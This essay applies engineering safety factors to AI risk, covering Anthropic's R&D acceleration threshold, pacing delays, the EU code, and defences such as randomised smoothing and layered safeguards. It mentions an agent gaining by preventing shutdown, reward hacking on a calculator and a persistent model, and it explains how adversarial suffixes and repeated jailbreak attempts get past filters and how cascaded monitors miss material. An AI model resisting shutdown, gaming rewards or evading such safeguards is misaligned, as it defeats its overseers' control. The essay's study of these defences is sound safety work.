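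METR examined AI research at Anthropic for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the threshold of 2 is treated as capacity and the measured 1.9 as demand, the ratio of capacity to demand was about 1.05. An engineer would not accept a beam with 5% spare strength if the load could be almost 50% larger than estimated.

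Whether Anthropic had reached a doubling depends on the measure. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, which is far beyond a doubling. Measured by benchmark scores, the company was just short of one. The policy specifies progress in capabilities and warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same thing. That choice is reasonable, but benchmark scores rise only after researchers have done the work.

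Anthropic had been close to the threshold since the summer. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

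On 10 November, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that a day earlier the company had said its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model and the filing was about where the research is heading.

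Acting on a forecast is the right way to use a margin when measurements lag. An engineer who expects heavier trucks next year strengthens the bridge this year. Anthropic had also admitted in its filings that it had recognized a significant past acceleration only after it happened. Outsiders can't judge the forecast, though. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could not discuss the forecasts for future models.

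Anthropic also revised the threshold as models approached it. Version 3.0 had described a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in capabilities, not productivity. Version 3.4 added that a constant rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It published each change with its reasons, and some of the changes cleared up real ambiguities. Still, it is hard to measure a margin against a limit state that needs a new definition every few months.

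### A margin in time

If a buffer measured in capability lasts only months, a developer can try to add time directly. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that how developers build AI can change the size of the risk. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports his proposal that a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is starting with 14 days.

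Suppose that a new generation of models takes six weeks to build and that each model is not used to develop its successor until the wait is over. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle from 42 days to 56, slowing progress to three quarters of its former speed. A 60-day wait would slow it to about 40%, and a 90-day wait to about 30%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

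Builders also wait before they put weight on new concrete, but they can crush samples to check whether it has reached the strength they need. Anthropic has no comparable test to show that a model is ready after 14 days. Its other delay is closer to the builders' practice. The company postponed training its next model from November to January and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. The delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, so the delay raised the capacity of the safeguards as well as holding back the demand on them.

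### Margins in rules and standards

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explicitly requires companies that sign its safety chapter to use a safety margin. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. Each company defines levels of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and applies the margin when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The margin must suit the risk and allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, assessments that are wrong because testers failed to bring out everything the model could do, and safeguards that people get around.

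The European AI code's safety margin covers much the same ground as a building code's: growth in the load, error in the calculation, and loss of resistance. But the European code gives no numbers. An American structural engineer has a stated factor for each kind of load, and a checker can see whether she has used it. Two AI companies could choose very different margins and both claim to have followed the code. However, the code lists the past accuracy of similar assessments as a consideration, and a company that kept records of its accuracy could derive a number from them.

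*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (Gipiškis et al., 2024), a catalogue for people who write AI standards, already includes a safety margin. Building standards committees similarly agreed on safety factors long before anyone could calculate them.

In 2020, Koen Holtman proposed using safety factors in the design of AI agents. An agent is a program that chooses its actions to score well on some objective, and a designer could build a safety factor into that objective. Suppose she calculates that an agent could gain at most 10 points by preventing people from switching it off, and she sets the penalty for doing so at 20. The possible gain is the demand, the penalty is the capacity, and the safety factor is 2. But the estimate of 10 may be wrong. If the agent finds a plan worth 50 points that nobody had thought of, the penalty is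 too small, just as a factor of 2 on the squash load was too small for the slender bar. Language models add another difficulty, because nobody can determine by examining a trained model what would count as a gain for it.

### A guaranteed distance around one input

One kind of safety margin for neural networks can be proved mathematically. People can often make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing a picture so slightly that nobody would notice. Randomised smoothing guarantees that no change below a certain size can alter the answer (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, 2019).

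The method adds random noise to the picture many times, asks the network about each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability of the most common answer, and pB that of the runner-up. If someone shifts the picture by a distance d, then in the worst case the first probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) and the second rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). Here Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ: it gives the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a probability. The answer can't change until the two are equal, which happens at the distance

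radius = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, this is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16, so no smaller shift can change the answer.

This candidate comes closest to a structural margin. The size of a change and the largest change the classifier can tolerate are both distances. The guarantee holds for every change within the radius, so it supports a worst-case claim. The radius divided by σ is 2.33, a distance in standard deviations much like the reliability index β. The designer can enlarge the radius by adding noise, as long as the network still recognizes the picture. Too much noise hides the picture and lowers pA.

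The scatter is also controlled, since anyone can estimate pA by sampling. If the model gives the same answer for all 100,000 noisy copies of an input, pA is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.9 at this noise level. A larger radius would need more samples.

The radius is small in practice. With a radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers for 49% of the pictures in a standard test. A standard picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 colour values between 0 and 1, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Brightening every value by one step out of 255, which nobody would see, moves the picture by about 1.5. The classifier may well still be right, but the proof no longer covers it. Rotating or blurring the picture usually moves it much further. Within the radius, the proof shows only that the answer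 doesn't change, so a classifier that was wrong about the original picture stays wrong.

Text is harder, because there is no obvious way to add a little noise to a word. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) describes a defense that deletes tokens instead. Some attackers add a string of meaningless tokens to the end of a dangerous request to get it past a filter. The defender can delete up to 20 tokens from the end, one at a time, and run the filter on the full message and each shortened version. If the attacker added at most 20 tokens, one of these 21 versions is the original request, so the filter will catch the attack if it would have caught that request on its own. This method causes more false alarms, because a harmless message may look harmful when part of it is missing.

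The calculation becomes infeasible if the extra tokens can be anywhere, because a message of 100 tokens has more than 10²⁰ versions with up to 20 tokens removed. The method also doesn't cover an attacker who rephrases the request, translates it, or spreads it over several conversations. Guarantees for language models have mostly concerned narrow changes such as added tokens, and are far from covering what a model might do over a week of independent work.

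### Several safeguards at once

Developers can also get a margin by using more safeguards than they would need if each one worked perfectly. Anthropic described four layers it was planning in 2024: rules on who may use a model, programs that immediately screen requests and answers, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to break its rules).

Shared weaknesses limit this margin, as they do when copies of one network check each other. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous requests, and 5% of each safeguard's misses come from a cause all three share, such as a language missing from their training data. The shared cause lets through 0.05 × 10% = 0.5% of dangerous requests. Independent misses add 0.095³, or about 0.09%, for a total of about 0.6%, compared with 0.1% if the safeguards failed independently.

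| Safeguards | Missed if independent | Missed if 5% of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three, each missing 10% | 0.1% | 0.59% |
| Four, each missing 10% | 0.01% | 0.51% |
| Three, each missing 5% | 0.01% | 0.26% |

A fourth safeguard of the same kind hardly helps, because the shared cause defeats it too. The Carola Bridge had many tendons, but they were all vulnerable to the same corrosion. Reducing the share of misses that have a common cause works better. If that share were only 1%, three safeguards that each miss 10% would together let through 0.2%. Nuclear engineers use the same calculation for backup pumps and generators, and estimate the share from records of past failures. AI developers have far fewer records.

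Some layers don't multiply in this way. Anthropic described one monitoring option in which a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, would scan everything and pass suspicious material to a larger one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This saves money, and the second check can reduce false alarms, but the larger model never receives what the small one fails to flag. If the small model misses 10% of the material it should flag, the pair misses at least 10%.

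The percentages also describe typical requests, and attackers look for the exceptions. Someone who makes 1,000 different attempts, each with an independent 0.6% chance of success, will almost certainly succeed at least once. Even if each attempt has a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one success is 63%. Safeguards that limit the number of attempts, for example by closing an attacker's account after the first few, may therefore reduce risk more than one would expect from their miss rate.

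### Can a margin be useful without a theory?

People have used margins successfully with very little theory. Carpenters allowed for knots in timber long before anyone could calculate their effect. Toxicologists often don't know how a substance does its damage, but they can still set a safe daily dose for people, commonly by dividing the highest dose that did no harm to animals by 100. One factor of 10 is for the difference between animals and people, and the other is for differences among people.

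There is a good argument for having a buffer even though nobody can say how large it should be, because a buffer of the wrong size can still be useful. If Anthropic's tests had triggered a factor of 3 early instead of the planned 6, its staff would still have had some warning, though less. A developer who is too cautious loses time and money, whereas one with no buffer finds out about a dangerous ability only when the model already has it.

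But these successful margins are all based on data from tests or past use. People have broken a great deal of timber, and toxicologists can compare substances for which they have results from both animals and people. Ellingwood's team could calibrate its factors to buildings that had stood for decades. No one has comparable data on AI systems that came close to a catastrophe at known levels of capability, and collecting it would be dangerous. Without such data, there is little more reason to choose a factor of 6 than 5 or 60. Anthropic needed a buffer larger than its testing interval, which is a sound reason for choosing more than 4 but not evidence of where the danger begins.

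A margin on one quantity also leaves others uncovered. OpenAI's long-running model caused trouble because of its persistence, which a buffer in effective compute would not have accounted for. Similarly, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had margins for weight, traffic and steady wind, but it collapsed when the wind set its deck twisting.

The objection is much weaker for common kinds of misbehaviour, because developers can estimate their forecasting errors from a record of earlier forecasts and outcomes, without a theory of networks. Suppose that 95% of a developer's forecasts fall within a factor of 5 of the real rate, and that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Their standard deviation is then ln 5/1.96, or 0.82. To reach a β of 3, the developer would release a model only if its forecast rate was at least e^(3 × 0.82), or about 12, times lower than the highest acceptable rate.

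OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were mostly about that accurate, but its forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. This bell curve would produce an error that large about once in 10,000 forecasts, and OpenAI had made only 20. A margin of 12 would not have covered the error, and the software mismatch that caused it was closer to a gross error than to ordinary scatter.
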